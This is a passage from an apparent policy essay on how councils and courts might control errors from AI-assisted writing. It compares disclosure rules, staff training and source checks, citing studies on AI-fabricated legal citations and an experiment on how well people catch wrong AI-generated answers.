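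The study did not measure errors, so the rules could have made authors more careful without making them more open. It also provides no useful evidence about bans, because only 27 journals prohibited AI outright, too few for He and Bu to analyse separately.

The evidence on training is weaker. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that lawyers continue to cite nonexistent cases despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 US federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that courts' inconsistent rules have done little to stop the problem, and calls for a stronger nationwide rule.

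These accounts show that training and court orders have not eliminated fake citations, but they don't show whether those measures have reduced them. The numbers could have risen because more lawyers use AI, and they leave out lawyers who caught a fake case because of their training. An institution could run a better test by training some teams a few months before others and comparing the share of unsupported claims in their reports.

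*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on source checks, in which 162 people in the US judged AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. They gave each participant one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or an AI-written explanation.

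| Aid | Average time for a correct judgment | Correct judgments | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. The overall scores look similar because people with the AI explanations accepted nearly every answer, including the 70% that were right. They were much worse at finding mistakes, which is the purpose of a check. The researchers had prompted the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Even so, an officer shouldn't rely on a second chatbot to verify what the first one wrote.

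Short extracts worked well for simple facts, such as the location of a study. People with the full text did best on answers that combined information from several parts of an article, although their lead over those with extracts was not statistically significant. The Ropery sentence combined information from two pages, so whoever checks it should read both in full.

Source checking has more direct support than the other controls, because Irons and colleagues measured whether people caught errors. But the participants were members of the public reading short articles, and even those with the full text missed about a quarter of the wrong answers. Neither this experiment nor the journal study followed office documents into official records, so a council cannot use them to estimate how many mistakes it would avoid.

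### Cost and frequent disclosure

At 45.8 seconds per claim, a report with 40 factual claims would take about half an hour to check. A council would probably need longer, because the participants in the experiment already had the right article in front of them, whereas a licensing officer might wait days for a police incident log. A council with few staff could start with claims that might change the decision or damage someone's reputation, such as the Ropery sentence, which might do both.

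When a writer skips the check, other people may have to do it. UIC Law Library describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for time spent dealing with AI fabrications. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that judges complain about fake citations taking time away from more urgent work. The only real case in one Texas brief was one the opposing lawyer had supplied.

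Another objection is that readers will ignore disclosures if they appear on every document. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight the words they liked and disliked in sample statements about AI. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. The exercise didn't test whether people stop reading warnings they see often, but the preferences it measured support making notices specific. Councillors would learn almost nothing from a line at the top of every report saying that "AI may have been used". A note beside one sentence, naming the tool used and the source someone checked, would be more useful. The council can keep the rest of its provenance notes in the case file.

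### Accuracy and what source checks miss

Some people argue that institutions should check whether a record is accurate rather than which tools staff used. A proposal in the National Law Review would require every citation in an electronic court filing to link to an authoritative legal source. Anyone could then confirm that a cited case exists without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the brief, and no lawyer would have to recognise or admit AI use. Readers would still have to open the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

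If a council can adopt only one control, it should check its sources, because that catches human mistakes as well as AI errors. But it still needs some record of the tools it used, so that it can answer questions about AI use truthfully and find other false sentences that came from the same AI answer.

A source check would have caught the invented West Ham match, because nobody could have produced a report of it. Such checks work less well when the source is wrong or leaves out how its author learned something. West Midlands Police told the safety advisory group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns about the match with Maccabi Tel Aviv. A checker might have found apparent support in the force's own assessment of the effect on local communities, which mentioned synagogue leaders worried about threats to their buildings. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the police had not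 heard this from the leaders directly, and the assessment left that out.

Selective emphasis is even harder to catch, because every sentence can be true. Suppose the licensing officer corrects her report to say that one serious assault took place inside the Ropery in 2023, which the newspaper confirms. If the club has since hired more door staff and had no further trouble, but the report leaves this out, it will still mislead councillors.

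Her search made that more likely, because she asked whether the club had had "any violent incidents" and even a perfect summary would have concentrated on violence. A checker who can see the query may notice this and search for evidence on the other side, such as police records of quiet weekends or the club's safety plan.

The council could also show the draft to the people it describes. The Home Affairs Committee thought West Midlands Police had missed a chance to hear a different view of the Israeli fans by not consulting Jewish supporters. The Ropery's manager would have an interest in defending the club, but she would probably know that the second assault happened at the taxi rank.
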